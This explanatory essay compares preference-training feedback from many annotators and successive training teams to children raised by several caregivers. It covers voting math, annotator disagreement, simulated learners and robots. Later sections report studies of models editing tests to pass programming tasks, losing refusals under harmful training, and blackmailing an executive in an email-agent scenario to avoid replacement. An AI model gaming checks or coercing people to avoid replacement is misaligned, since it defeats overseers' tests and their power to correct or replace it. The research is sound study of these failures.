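Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

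P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where exp(x) means e to the power x. This equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), the formula behind the 65% chance in Amina's comparison. Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the better answer 73%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

Developers can also work backwards from choices to scores. If 60% of annotators choose A over B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. That split could arise because each annotator would pick A six times out of ten, or because 60% of them would always pick A and the other 40% would always pick B. Bradley–Terry assumes that everyone shares one set of scores and departs from it only by chance, which describes the first case but not the second.

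Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices can't reveal which explanation of a disagreement is right, however many choices a company collects. They also add another possible explanation, that annotators have no preference but the form requires a choice. An even split could come from people who are all wavering, from two equal groups who are each certain, or from people who don't care.

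### Random error and lasting differences

Random error averages out when a company asks more people. Suppose one answer really is better and each annotator misjudges it independently with probability e. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong. An agreement rate of 73%, close to OpenAI's figure for InstructGPT, therefore gives

(1 − e)² + e² = 0.73

and e is about 0.16, or one mistake in every six comparisons. If the company asks five people and follows the majority, at least three must err for the result to be wrong, which happens about 3% of the time.

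Lasting disagreements between annotators differ from random mistakes. Suppose 40% of annotators firmly believe that an answer about a drug's side effects should send the reader to a doctor, while 60% prefer a blunt answer. If five annotators are picked at random and the majority decides, the doctor answer will win about 32% of the time, because chance sometimes puts three or more of the minority on the panel. With 500 annotators, it will almost never win. The larger panel gives a more stable result, but the 40% weren't making a mistake, and the final label doesn't record their view.

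A company can tell error from lasting difference by showing the same annotator the same comparison twice. Saravanan and colleagues prove a simple relation between the two rates of disagreement:

disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = τ / 2

Here τ measures lasting disagreement. It is 0 if everyone has the same leanings and 1 if annotators split into two equal camps that always give opposite answers. Say two annotators disagree 27% of the time. If each also contradicts herself 27% of the time, τ is 0 and all the disagreement is random. If each contradicts herself only 7% of the time, τ is 0.4.

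Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on simulated data. Their proof also assumes that the second answer doesn't depend on the first. An annotator who remembers her earlier choice may just repeat it, which would make a guess look like a firmly held view.

### How much real disagreement is systematic

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often more than one to a pair. The most common cause was disagreement over how long and detailed an answer should be, which played a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Vague prompts played a part in about a fifth. For example, when a user asked the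 model to pretend to be a database server, annotators disagreed about whether it should describe itself or act the part.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimate that such factors influence over 75% of disagreements, and conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste. That is plausible, but a disagreement about length may not last, because the same annotator might prefer the longer answer in the morning and the shorter one in the afternoon, when tired.

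*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared groups of annotators instead. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged every pair of responses in MultiPref. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Random error could explain much of this. If all four people erred 16% of the time and had only two answers to choose from, the groups would still choose opposite winners in about 7% of such cases. This estimate is rough because the real annotators could also declare a tie, but it suggests that any lasting difference between experts and crowdworkers may be smaller than the 9.2% implies.

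Annotators also sometimes contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person had rated the same or very similar material twice, on a scale of 0 to 100. In the PRISM dataset, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in about 20% of cases. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, one person rated the harm of two similarly worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0.

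The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Errors that lean one way don't average out, so a company can't assume that collecting more ratings will make the contradictory ones harmless. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, though, because someone who rates nearly everything at 100 can't be very inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

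Lasting differences between annotators are probably common, especially about style. But the 75% figure likely overstates them, because it includes every disagreement with a recognisable cause, even when the annotators wouldn't make the same choices again.

### When the compromise wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what happens when a reward model receives judgments from people who differ in lasting ways. They call anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the reward model "hidden context", such as who the annotator is or which instructions she was following. They prove that the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. The Borda count scores each answer by adding up the shares of annotators who prefer it to each alternative.

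Suppose annotators rank three answers to a question about a drug's side effects. Answer A lists them bluntly, B lists them and suggests asking a doctor, and C only suggests asking a doctor. 60% of the annotators want the facts and rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst. The other 40% think the suggestion to ask a doctor is essential and rank them B, C, A.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Total |
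|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: blunt list | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B: list and doctor | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C: doctor only | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B gets the highest total, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these shares would score B about 0.31 above A, and so would predict that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do. The prediction is wrong because the model has to fit all three comparisons with one set of scores, and B's score is raised by the fact that every annotator prefers B to C.

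So the winner depends on C, which nobody ranks first. If the developers had left out C, A would have won by 60% to 40%. The proof assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often, but in practice developers decide which answers to compare. Annotators could also change the winner by lying. If the 60% falsely ranked C above B, A would win with a score of 1.2, against 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B. To do this, they would need to know roughly how others were voting, which paid annotators seldom do.

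In this example the Borda winner looks like a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks B last. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where the result could hurt a minority. A chatbot advises school students on applying to college, and most of its users come from well-off families. Most users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for college, so preference training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The majority gains slightly, but a poorer student may never learn that she could afford to go. Comparisons record which answer a student prefers but not how much she needs it, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit to users from comparisons alone.

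They show that preference training ranks answers by their average benefit, as a developer would hope, if the differences between annotators affect every answer in the same random way. Problems arise when some answers divide people and others do not.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the person whose preferences the scores fit as a "mythical user". They calculated how badly real users could fare if a model served this mythical user instead. The result depends on a number β, which is high when people's choices follow their preferences closely. With only one comparison from each person, no method can guarantee that users get more than about 2/β of the best possible average benefit, or a fifth if β is 10. Nash learning, an alternative to standard preference training, reaches this limit. It chooses an answer, or a mixture of answers, that no other would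 beat in direct comparisons, so it would choose A in the example above. Standard preference training can guarantee no more than about 1/β, and sometimes far less when training also keeps the model close to an earlier version, as it usually does.

These are theoretical worst cases, not measurements of a chatbot. Nash learning isn't always better, either. If the 60% only mildly preferred A and the 40% badly needed the advice about a doctor, B would be the better answer on average.

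A child with several caregivers starts by hearing each one's particular view, and may then work out a compromise of this kind for herself. A model that learns to give answer B, however, may be following a ranking that none of its annotators holds.

### Shuffled and successive feedback

Developers normally shuffle the comparisons within a training run, so a judgment from the first week of a project can come after one from the last week. The training order can still make a small difference, but it doesn't depend on who worked first.

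Studies of caregiver turnover concern children who are raised by one caregiver after another. A boy who lives with his grandmother until he is four and then with a foster mother already has expectations of adults when he moves, and the foster mother has to deal with them. If developers pool and shuffle all of a model's feedback before training, the model doesn't learn from one annotator after another in this way. The studies therefore have little bearing on such a model, even if hundreds of annotators came and went while the company was collecting the feedback.

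Order matters again when developers train a model in successive rounds. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on two sets of preferences, one after the other, in both orders. They measured how often training had moved the model towards the answer that annotators preferred, with 50% meaning no overall change. In Anthropic's 2022 data, the second round weakened the effect of the first in both orders. Training on helpfulness reduced the harmlessness score from 67.0% to 61.4%, and training on harmlessness reduced the helpfulness score from 66.1% to 55.4%.

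However, the latest round of training does not always override earlier ones. In another dataset, where the preference for harmless answers was much stronger, the harmlessness score stayed at about 96% after training on helpfulness. A later team may therefore override some of the earlier teams' work and leave the rest almost unchanged. Bhandari and colleagues varied the goals of the feedback but not the people giving it, and their two rounds used mostly different prompts. Experiments in which new feedback directly contradicts the old are a harder test of whether earlier training lasts.

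Successive training can also leave a record of its order in the model. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on different sets of named things, one after another. They could then tell from the model's internal activity which sets it had been trained on most recently, even after further training on mixed data. The experiment used facts rather than preferences, but the result makes it harder to assume that a final round of shuffled training would erase the order.

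### Rules that disagree with themselves

Giving every grader model the same constitution doesn't fully avoid the problem, because written principles can conflict too. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that principles settle a comparison only when they all favour the same answer. If they conflict, or if none of them favours either answer, the annotator or grader model has to decide. Different judges then prioritise different principles. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) cites an analysis in which the principles given priority in such conflicts varied between datasets and annotators.

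*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looks for such conflicts in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. The researchers used language models to write over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's costs. Grader models then checked five OpenAI models' answers against the rules. They judged that all five answers broke the rules on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where the models differed most from each other. When several different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that satisfies them, and the researchers found contradictory principles behind such cases.

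The graders, three leading models of the time from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also disagreed with each other. Any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time. That is within the range for human annotators, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Much of the disagreement came from different interpretations of the same words.

OpenAI's rules include a way to settle some conflicts. According to *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026), each section has a level of authority, and a principle from a higher level overrides one from a lower level. This resembles a household where the father's ban on biscuits overrides the grandmother's permission. The ranking does not settle conflicts between principles at the same level.

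Grader models also agree with some groups of people more than others. Jha found that three freely available models agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. The models also reversed their choice in 24–45% of cases when the two answers were swapped. A company that replaces its annotators with one grader may therefore still get inconsistent feedback.

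### Keeping disagreement visible

Many developers reduce several judgments to a majority label before training, which makes a 3–2 vote look the same as a 5–0 vote. Training on every judgment separately should narrow the gap between two answers' scores when annotators disagree about which is better. But when Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried it, their reward models still scored divisive answers almost as decisively as answers that annotators agreed on. Even a small gap is ambiguous because, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) notes, it doesn't represent the disagreement as uncertainty.

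One remedy, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, is to give each answer a range of scores that is wide when people disagree about the answer and narrow when they agree. They tested this on Anthropic's data, half of which favors helpful answers and half harmless ones, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13.4%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%.

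This remedy is relatively easy to apply because it doesn't need annotators' names, but it doesn't show who disagrees. Judging every answer by its worst scores also favours caution, which would suit a question about weapons better than one about poetry. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds that comparisons alone can't determine both the middle and the width of a range. Its method needs extra labels, which can come from other reward models or from grader models.

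Developers can also fit scores to individual annotators. *PEBS* (2026) observes that people use a scale of 0 to 100 differently, so a model of the average annotator fits no actual person. Its method corrects for each annotator's habits but pulls the corrections towards the group average to avoid reading too much into a few ratings. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that separate reward models for groups of workers fitted each group better than a shared model, but leaves open whether the improvement justifies the extra computing. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) examines whether a single model can infer a new person's preferences from a few comparisons.

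Most of these methods require data that show which judgments came from the same person and include enough judgments from each person, and such data are scarce. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Half the annotators completed 26 conversations or more, while the typical number in PRISM was six. Keeping annotators' identities may also put their privacy at risk, which is a reason to look for methods that don't need identities, such as the one in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026).

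Whether the expense is worthwhile depends on the annotators' role, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three. If annotators extend the developers' own judgment, a disagreement usually means someone misread the instructions, and training annotators better may be the right response. If they provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a medical answer is correct, giving reliable annotators more weight makes sense. But if they have authority as representatives of the public, a developer who treats the 40% as noise in effect denies them a say.

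Training a reward model to follow each person's preferences can also make it worse at judging safety and reasoning. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes tests in which researchers started with a reward model that had learned to judge both and retrained it for individual annotators. In two of three datasets, it became better at predicting what each person liked but substantially worse at judging safety and reasoning. In the third, where there was little individual taste to learn, it hardly changed.

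## Experiments with artificial learners whose feedback changes or conflicts

Researchers can remove an artificial learner's caregivers, or have them contradict each other for months, and then repeat the training with one thing changed. They can't do this to children for an experiment. The artificial learners studied this way range from a simulated arrow in a grid to robots and language models.

### A caregiver who leaves

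Rong and Kleiman-Weiner put their simulated learner, a red arrow, in a five-by-five grid. The grid also contains a green square and three obstacles, whose positions vary at random. A round lasts 20 steps, and at each step the arrow can turn or move forward. Every move forward subtracts 0.045 points. The caregiver's only action is to give 0.4 points whenever the arrow reaches the green square.

The learner therefore loses 0.225 points on a trip of five squares and gains 0.4. Through trial and error, it gets steadily better at reaching the square. After 6,000 rounds, the caregiver leaves. The learner still loses 0.225 points on the same trip but gains nothing, and it soon stops reaching the square.

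Children don't usually give up everything their parents taught them as soon as the parents leave the room. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that children internalise their caregivers' rewards, and they built a second learner that does something similar. It stores the rewards it receives and uses them to train a small neural network, which predicts the reward for any action in any situation. The learner then tries to maximise

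U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

Here Rₑ is the cost of moving, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the predicted reward. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when she is absent, so the predicted reward replaces hers when she leaves.

This learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. After training with one obstacle, it also practised alone on grids with five, using only its predicted rewards, and did about as well as a learner that still had a caregiver. In a version where the caregiver rewarded helpfulness, the arrow had to move a boulder so that another player could reach its goal. The second learner kept doing this after the caregiver had left.

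The results were worse when the neural network had only a twelfth of the usual data. After the caregiver left, the learner's predicted rewards went up while its visits to the green square went down. The network made inconsistent predictions, and the learner exploited them by moving in loops that never reached the square.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner connect the network to the internal working model of attachment theory, the lasting expectations a child learns from her caregivers about how others will treat her. The connection is fairly loose. Two toddlers whose parents praise the same behaviour could still have different working models if one expects comfort when she falls over and the other expects to be ignored. The network predicts which actions earn a reward, but not whether anyone will come when the learner needs help, so it is closer to what people ordinarily call a conscience.

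The experiments have only one caregiver, but we can roughly infer from their design what would happen with more. The network receives the situation and the action, but no information about who gave the reward. Twelve caregivers who each stayed for a twelfth of the time and gave the same rewards would produce as much data as one who stayed throughout. Turnover alone would therefore make no difference to this learner, as long as the caregivers' combined time was long enough.

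But disagreement between caregivers would matter. If a second caregiver took away 0.4 points whenever the arrow reached the green square, and each caregiver was present half the time, the network would learn to predict roughly the average, which is zero. The learner would then have no reason to visit the square once both caregivers had gone. If the grid also showed which caregiver was present, the network could learn both rules, much as the girl with the biscuits can, but its predictions for a grid with no caregiver would be unreliable.

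### Responsive and unresponsive caregivers

*Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (2023) compares caregivers who differ in how often they respond. In one experiment, a simulated infant points at things, and the simulation randomly determines at the start of each round whether the caregiver will respond in that round. The probability of a response is fixed throughout training at 95% or 99% for attentive caregivers and 5% or 1% for inattentive ones.

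This comparison varies how often the caregivers respond, not how predictable they are. A caregiver who responds in 1% of rounds is exactly as predictable as one who responds in 99%, since both leave about 0.08 bits of uncertainty per round. One who responds in 80% of rounds is much more attentive than the 1% caregiver but less predictable, leaving 0.72 bits. To study erratic care separately, researchers would have to compare caregivers who respond equally often but in more or less regular patterns.

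Many simulated infants have no caregiver. *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (Vaculinova and Hoffmann, 2026) describes a simulator that adds one. It replays real episodes of holding and soothing, and records whether each touch on the infant's body came from the infant, the caregiver or the surroundings. A study of multiple caregiving would also need a record of which caregiver touched the infant.

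### Robots that call for comfort

Some robots have a simple version of the control system that Bowlby described. In *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot* (2014), Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero placed a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in front of a table of coloured cubes and balls. The robot could step sideways between seven places. At each one, two neural networks learned the shapes, colours and positions of the objects in view.

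A number called arousal rises when the networks have trouble with what the camera shows. Above 0.6, the robot stops exploring and looks for a human face. Below 0.4, it moves along the table to find something new, and in between it stays where it is and keeps learning. A pat on the head or the sight of a face raises a second number, comfort, which lowers arousal.

The researchers gave the robot two profiles, "needy" and "independent", that differed only in how the robot processed comfort. After contact ended, the needy robot kept 70% of its comfort from one step to the next, and the independent robot kept 95%. A step took about 0.3 seconds, so after three seconds the needy robot had about 3% of its comfort left and the independent one had about 60%.

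In the first two experiments, a caregiver answered every call after one second. With only a few objects on the table, the two robots moved along it at about the same pace, although the needy one called far more often. On a crowded table, the needy robot took about 170 seconds to cover the table twice, compared with 140 for the independent one. Hiolle and colleagues conclude that the independent robot explored more and the needy robot learned more. The evidence about learning is weaker, because they inferred it from how long arousal stayed at a medium level and did not report testing what each robot remembered.

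The robot shows two of the six signs of attachment in a basic form: an inner state that contact regulates, and freer exploration after comfort. But it doesn't recognise anyone, because its software detects a face without identifying whose it is. No person took part in these two experiments. The researchers wanted exact timing, so they had a program set the face and touch signals directly. If a hundred people took turns patting the robot's head, the changes of person would have no effect as long as everyone was equally prompt.

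In *Eliciting Caregiving Behavior in Dyadic Human-Robot Attachment-Like Interactions*, Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues (2012) used an Aibo robot dog that explored a children's play mat and called for attention when it met too many new things. The person looking after it could comfort it or leave it to cope. On average, people preferred the needy version, which they found more responsive.

In the experiments described so far, the designers chose how needy each profile would be. The same is true of the humanoid robot in *Validating a Cortisol-Inspired Framework for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), which has a simulated stress hormone and either an "avoidant" or an "anxious" profile. Robots with fixed profiles can show how an attachment style affects behaviour, but not how an upbringing produces one.

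In a third experiment, Hiolle and colleagues came closer to that by letting the Nao shift between the needy and independent profiles depending on its caregiver's responsiveness. Some of Petters's simulated infants also adapt. Their anxiety rises in unfamiliar situations, and they learn from whether approaching their carer relieved it. Hiolle and colleagues report that patterns resembling Ainsworth's categories emerged in these simulations, depending on the carer's sensitivity. But that sensitivity was a fixed number, and each infant had only one carer.

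### Four kinds of parental response

Parents give several kinds of feedback at once, which makes it hard to tell what each kind does. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, separated them by using small language models in place of children. They first trained the models on up to 10 million words of speech to children from CHILDES, a large collection of family conversations. Then they fitted reward models to parents' responses to their children in the same collection, and trained copies of the language models on one kind of response at a time.

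The first kind, structural alignment, means reusing the child's sentence pattern, as when a child says "I eat" and a parent replies "Mommy eats too". The second is whether the parent understood. An "okay" suggests they did, while a "what?" suggests they may not have. The third is whether the parent stays on the child's topic, and the fourth is warmth, such as "that's amazing!" The table shows how much each reward changed the estimated chance that a sentence from the model was grammatical.

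| Response that guided the reward | Change after 1 million words | Change after 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing the child's sentence pattern | +7.7 points | +6.0 points |
| Not asking "what?" | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Saying "okay" or "yeah" | +1.7 (may be chance) | +1.7 (may be chance) |
| Warmth | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Staying on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

Reusing a child's pattern probably helps because adults tend to repeat well-formed sentences, so the reward favours correct grammar even if parents don't mean to teach it. Staying on topic may have the opposite effect because parents often correct a mistake by rephrasing it, so their reply stays close to what the child said and the reward model scores the mistake highly. Warmth made the models' sentences longer, which gave them more room for errors.

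None of the four kinds of feedback reliably improved the models' scores on standard tests, where a model must give a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. A reward that directly targeted grammatical errors did improve their scores. The models trained on parents' responses may therefore have learned to produce safer sentences without learning much new grammar.

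This finding matters for multiple caregiving because it shows that well-meaning adults can push a learner in opposite directions without disagreeing about anything. A grandmother who praises everything and a father who often says "what?" might both want the child to speak well. Liu and colleagues didn't combine the rewards, so it is unclear whether their effects would cancel out. Their reward models also pooled the parents in the collection and scored a child's sentence without information about who was listening, so each language model learned from something like an average parent.

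### Training a model to break its constitution

Some effects of a first round of preference training can survive a second round, but the two rounds may conflict very little. A harder test is to teach a model a rule and then reward it for breaking that rule. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) did this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* with gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small, freely available model from OpenAI. Of these experiments, theirs most closely resembles a later developer team undoing an earlier team's work.

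They began by training the model on a constitution with five rules. Three were serious: avoid harm, be honest, and never game an evaluation. The other two were to be pro-America and to prefer six listed cheeses to six European ones. The original model had neither preference, so the researchers could easily tell whether it had learned them. The training had three stages:

- The model learned to predict documents that described the rules in various settings.
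- It learned from sample answers that followed the rules.
- It went through reinforcement learning, in which a grader model scored its answers against the constitution.

After this, the model almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company.

The researchers then trained the model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, for example by editing the tests. This kind of cheating, called reward hacking, directly contradicted the rule about evaluations. They measured the result on new programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. The instructions told the model to stop and point out any faulty tests.

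The original model, without the constitution, cheated on 3% of one set of these tasks before training and 38% after. Two models with the constitution also learned to cheat. The first had learned that it should follow the rules because the constitution assigned them, and the second had learned that the rules served American interests. For comparison, the researchers trained copies of both on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, where editing the tests would not work.

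| Model and measure | After ordinary programming training | After training that rewarded cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules: cheating on impossible tasks | 0.5% | 52% |
| Rules based on American interests: cheating on impossible tasks | 6.4% | 13% |
| Assigned rules: lying on factual questions | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| Rules based on American interests: lying on factual questions | 22.7% | 20.0% |

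Khursheed and colleagues do not treat the difference between 52% and 13% as evidence for giving a model reasons, because results varied so much between repeated training runs. Both models already lied on about 18% of the questions before either kind of programming training. Most of the later rise in the first model also appeared after training on ordinary bug-fixing, so a change that follows a new round of training need not come from a conflict with the old one.

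Some of the character training survived. On short written tasks, such as a thank-you note that would be graded by counting grateful phrases, the models with a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training. The taste in cheese mostly survived too. The preference for American companies often faded, even after ordinary bug-fixing, which lowered it to 59.5% in one model and 77.0% in the other.

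Chance also affected whether a preference survived later training. After the cheating training, one run of the model with assigned rules still chose the listed cheese in 359 of 360 questions (99.7%). Another run, with the same constitution and the same kind of later training, chose it in only 46.4%. Two generations of a chatbot could therefore differ even if there were no difference between the teams that trained them.

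The researchers also tried rewarding models for following the constitution and for cheating at the same time, with constitution questions making up about a quarter of the training. This did not reduce cheating on the programming tasks, but it did on the short written ones, where the models cheated on 26% and 24% of tasks, compared with 37% when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat instead. Continuing the earlier team's training may therefore preserve its effects in situations similar to that training, but do little where the later team rewards the opposite behavior.

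In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded answers to some harmful requests. The earlier character training slowed the loss of refusals but did not prevent it.

A real developer team would rarely undo its predecessors' work deliberately like this, though it could reward cheating by accident if its programming tasks had loopholes. The experiment used one small model and trained it only once on each constitution. It also changed what the training rewarded, not who did the training. Khursheed ran both stages, and programs and grader models gave the rewards.

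### Does character training last?

Other recent studies disagree about this. Khursheed and colleagues summarize three of them as finding that earlier training largely held up. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of training on documents about a constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026) found that models rewarded for beneficial traits later resisted harmful training better than models trained with the same amount of computing. Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims), and the effect weakened only slightly under further training to improve their abilities.

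Other results in the same summary are less encouraging. Korbak and colleagues (2026) found that some effects of early alignment training disappeared during later training for capabilities. Baines and colleagues (2026) found that a small proportion of conflicting examples was enough to erase such effects. Jose and Stastny (2026) found that training models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable did not stop the models from misbehaving more widely once they had learned to reward hack.

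Khursheed and colleagues suggest that character training may last when later training doesn't reward the opposite behaviour. That would explain the results of Kutasov and Schoen, and why the constitution still made a difference on thank-you notes, which were unlike the programming tasks that had rewarded cheating. It doesn't explain everything, because the later training in Korbak's study was for abilities, and bug-fixing has nothing to do with a preference for American companies. It also isn't obvious why a taste in cheese should last longer than that preference.

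A later team can probably undo an earlier team's work if it rewards the opposite behaviour for long enough, and it may weaken some of that work unintentionally. None of these studies gives a reliable way to predict which parts will survive, so assuming that a model keeps the character its first team gave it is as risky as assuming that each new team starts afresh.

### Trust, threat and blackmail

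Hryszko compares disorganised attachment to a conflict within one course of training, in which a model is rewarded both for pleasing users and for suspecting them. He theorises that a model trained this way usually tries to please but turns to coercion when threatened.

To test this, he gave four models the role of Alex, an assistant that manages a company's email. In the emails, Alex finds that the chief executive is having an affair and that an executive plans to replace Alex with another system. Some trials began with neutral facts about the company. In others, the model first read that its colleagues had valued its judgment for 18 months and that nobody was testing it. In a third group, it first read that staff doubted whether AI could be trusted and that a coming review would decide its future. He ran 200 trials per model with each opening.

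The trusting opening cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of coercive outputs from 41.5% to 19.0%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Rates in the other models were too low for a useful comparison, at 4.5% to 7.5% in Grok-4, 1.5% to 3.0% in Claude Opus 4 and zero in GPT-4o.

Hryszko's theory also predicted that distrust would increase coercion, but Gemini's rate was 37.5% with the distrustful opening and 41.5% with the neutral one. The trusting opening described a long working relationship, praised the model and denied that the situation was a test. Any of these differences from the neutral opening might have caused the drop in coercion seen with the trusting one.

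In a second experiment, with 600 trials on Gemini alone, the model could write private notes in some trials but not in others. The trusting opening reduced coercion by 22 percentage points when Gemini could write notes and by about 7 when it couldn't. Hryszko infers that the model needs room to reason before trust can affect its behaviour. But the difference between those two reductions has a p-value of about 0.12, calculated from the published rates, so it could easily be chance. When notes were allowed, Gemini also wrote them in only 27% of trials with the trusting opening, compared with 70% with the neutral one. If the notes made trust effective, one might expect Gemini to have written more of them after the trusting opening.

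The notes suggest that the opening affected even models whose behaviour hardly changed. With the trusting opening, the share of Claude Opus 4's notes that mentioned leverage or bargaining fell from 80% to 40%, and the share that mentioned hiding intentions fell from 14.5% to 1%. Some of the other changes may just echo the prompt. Notes that mentioned trust, colleagues or belonging became more common with the distrustful opening too, probably because it also mentions colleagues and trust.

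The trials varied only the prompts, so they can't show that conflicting trainers caused the coercion. A simpler explanation is that the models learned how people behave from ordinary text, such as stories and news reports, in which valued colleagues seldom blackmail anyone. A model trained without red-teaming might respond to the trusting opening the same way.

Hryszko proposes a better test: training models on different proportions of hostile and cooperative material. His theory would gain real support if coercion under threat became more common as the proportions became more equal. Even then, the comparison with disorganised attachment would be incomplete because, as he acknowledges, a child forms such a pattern with a specific caregiver, while a model's training involves a whole class of evaluators.

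### Changing the people and nothing else

None of the experiments described here changes who gives the feedback while keeping the feedback itself the same. Such an experiment is worth doing only with a learner that can tell its annotators apart, because the change would not affect a learner that receives no information about them.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's grid would be an easy place to start. Researchers could show the caregiver as a coloured dot in the corner. One learner would have a red caregiver for all 6,000 rounds, while another would get a caregiver of a new colour every 500 rounds. Every caregiver would give 0.4 points for reaching the green square. Both learners would then meet a caregiver in a colour they had never seen.

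The learner with twelve caregivers might well do better, because it would have had good reason to ignore the colour. The other learner might have learned to expect rewards only when the dot was red. Turnover would then have made the learner more adaptable, contrary to what one would expect from the London nurseries. But the learner has no drive to stay near a particular caregiver, so a caregiver's departure can harm only the accuracy of its predictions.

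In a similar experiment, researchers could train two language models on the same set of comparisons, with a code for the annotator in each prompt. The first model's prompts would all carry one code, and the second's would carry a hundred codes in succession. The researchers could train two more models in the same way on judgments that contradict each other. Comparing all four would show how much of any harm came from the changing codes, how much came from the contradictions, and whether contradictions do less harm when the model can link each judgment to a familiar code.

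## What models say about their own upbringing

Psychologists can't interview a one-year-old about her caregivers, so they watch what she does when her mother leaves the room. But a chatbot will answer questions about its training at length. In two recent studies, some chatbots described a frightening childhood or scored as anxious on a test of adult attachment, which sound like effects of unstable care.

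### Chatbots as therapy clients

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (December 2025, revised July 2026) cast ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients. A researcher played the therapist and promised that the model would be "safe, supported and heard". The questions were ones therapists use with people, about early experiences, relationships, failure and the future, and none described training as a childhood or a punishment.

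Some models have compared their own training to an upbringing. Gemini likened pretraining to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once". It called preference training its adolescence, with "Strict Parents", and red-teaming "gaslighting on an industrial scale". Grok described frustration at "invisible walls" from its early training. ChatGPT was more guarded but described the strain of being evaluated both on helping people and on stopping them. Claude declined to describe itself this way, saying it had no feelings or inner experience, and turned the conversation back to the person asking.

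Some of this material must come from reading. Preference training uses scores to change a model's weights, but a model can't learn from a score that the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Gemini used that name, so it must have learned it from text. It also traced its fear of mistakes to a "100 Billion Dollar Error" about the James Webb telescope, which it called a specific memory. The error was real, but an earlier Google chatbot, Bard, made it in 2023, before Google released Gemini. Gemini could have learned of it from the wide newspaper coverage.

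The stories also contain little about caregivers who come and go. Gemini describes its strict parents as an unnamed group, and none of the answers that Khadangi and colleagues quote mentions an annotator leaving or taking over from another. The models wrote instead about being replaced themselves by a newer system.

### What the controls changed

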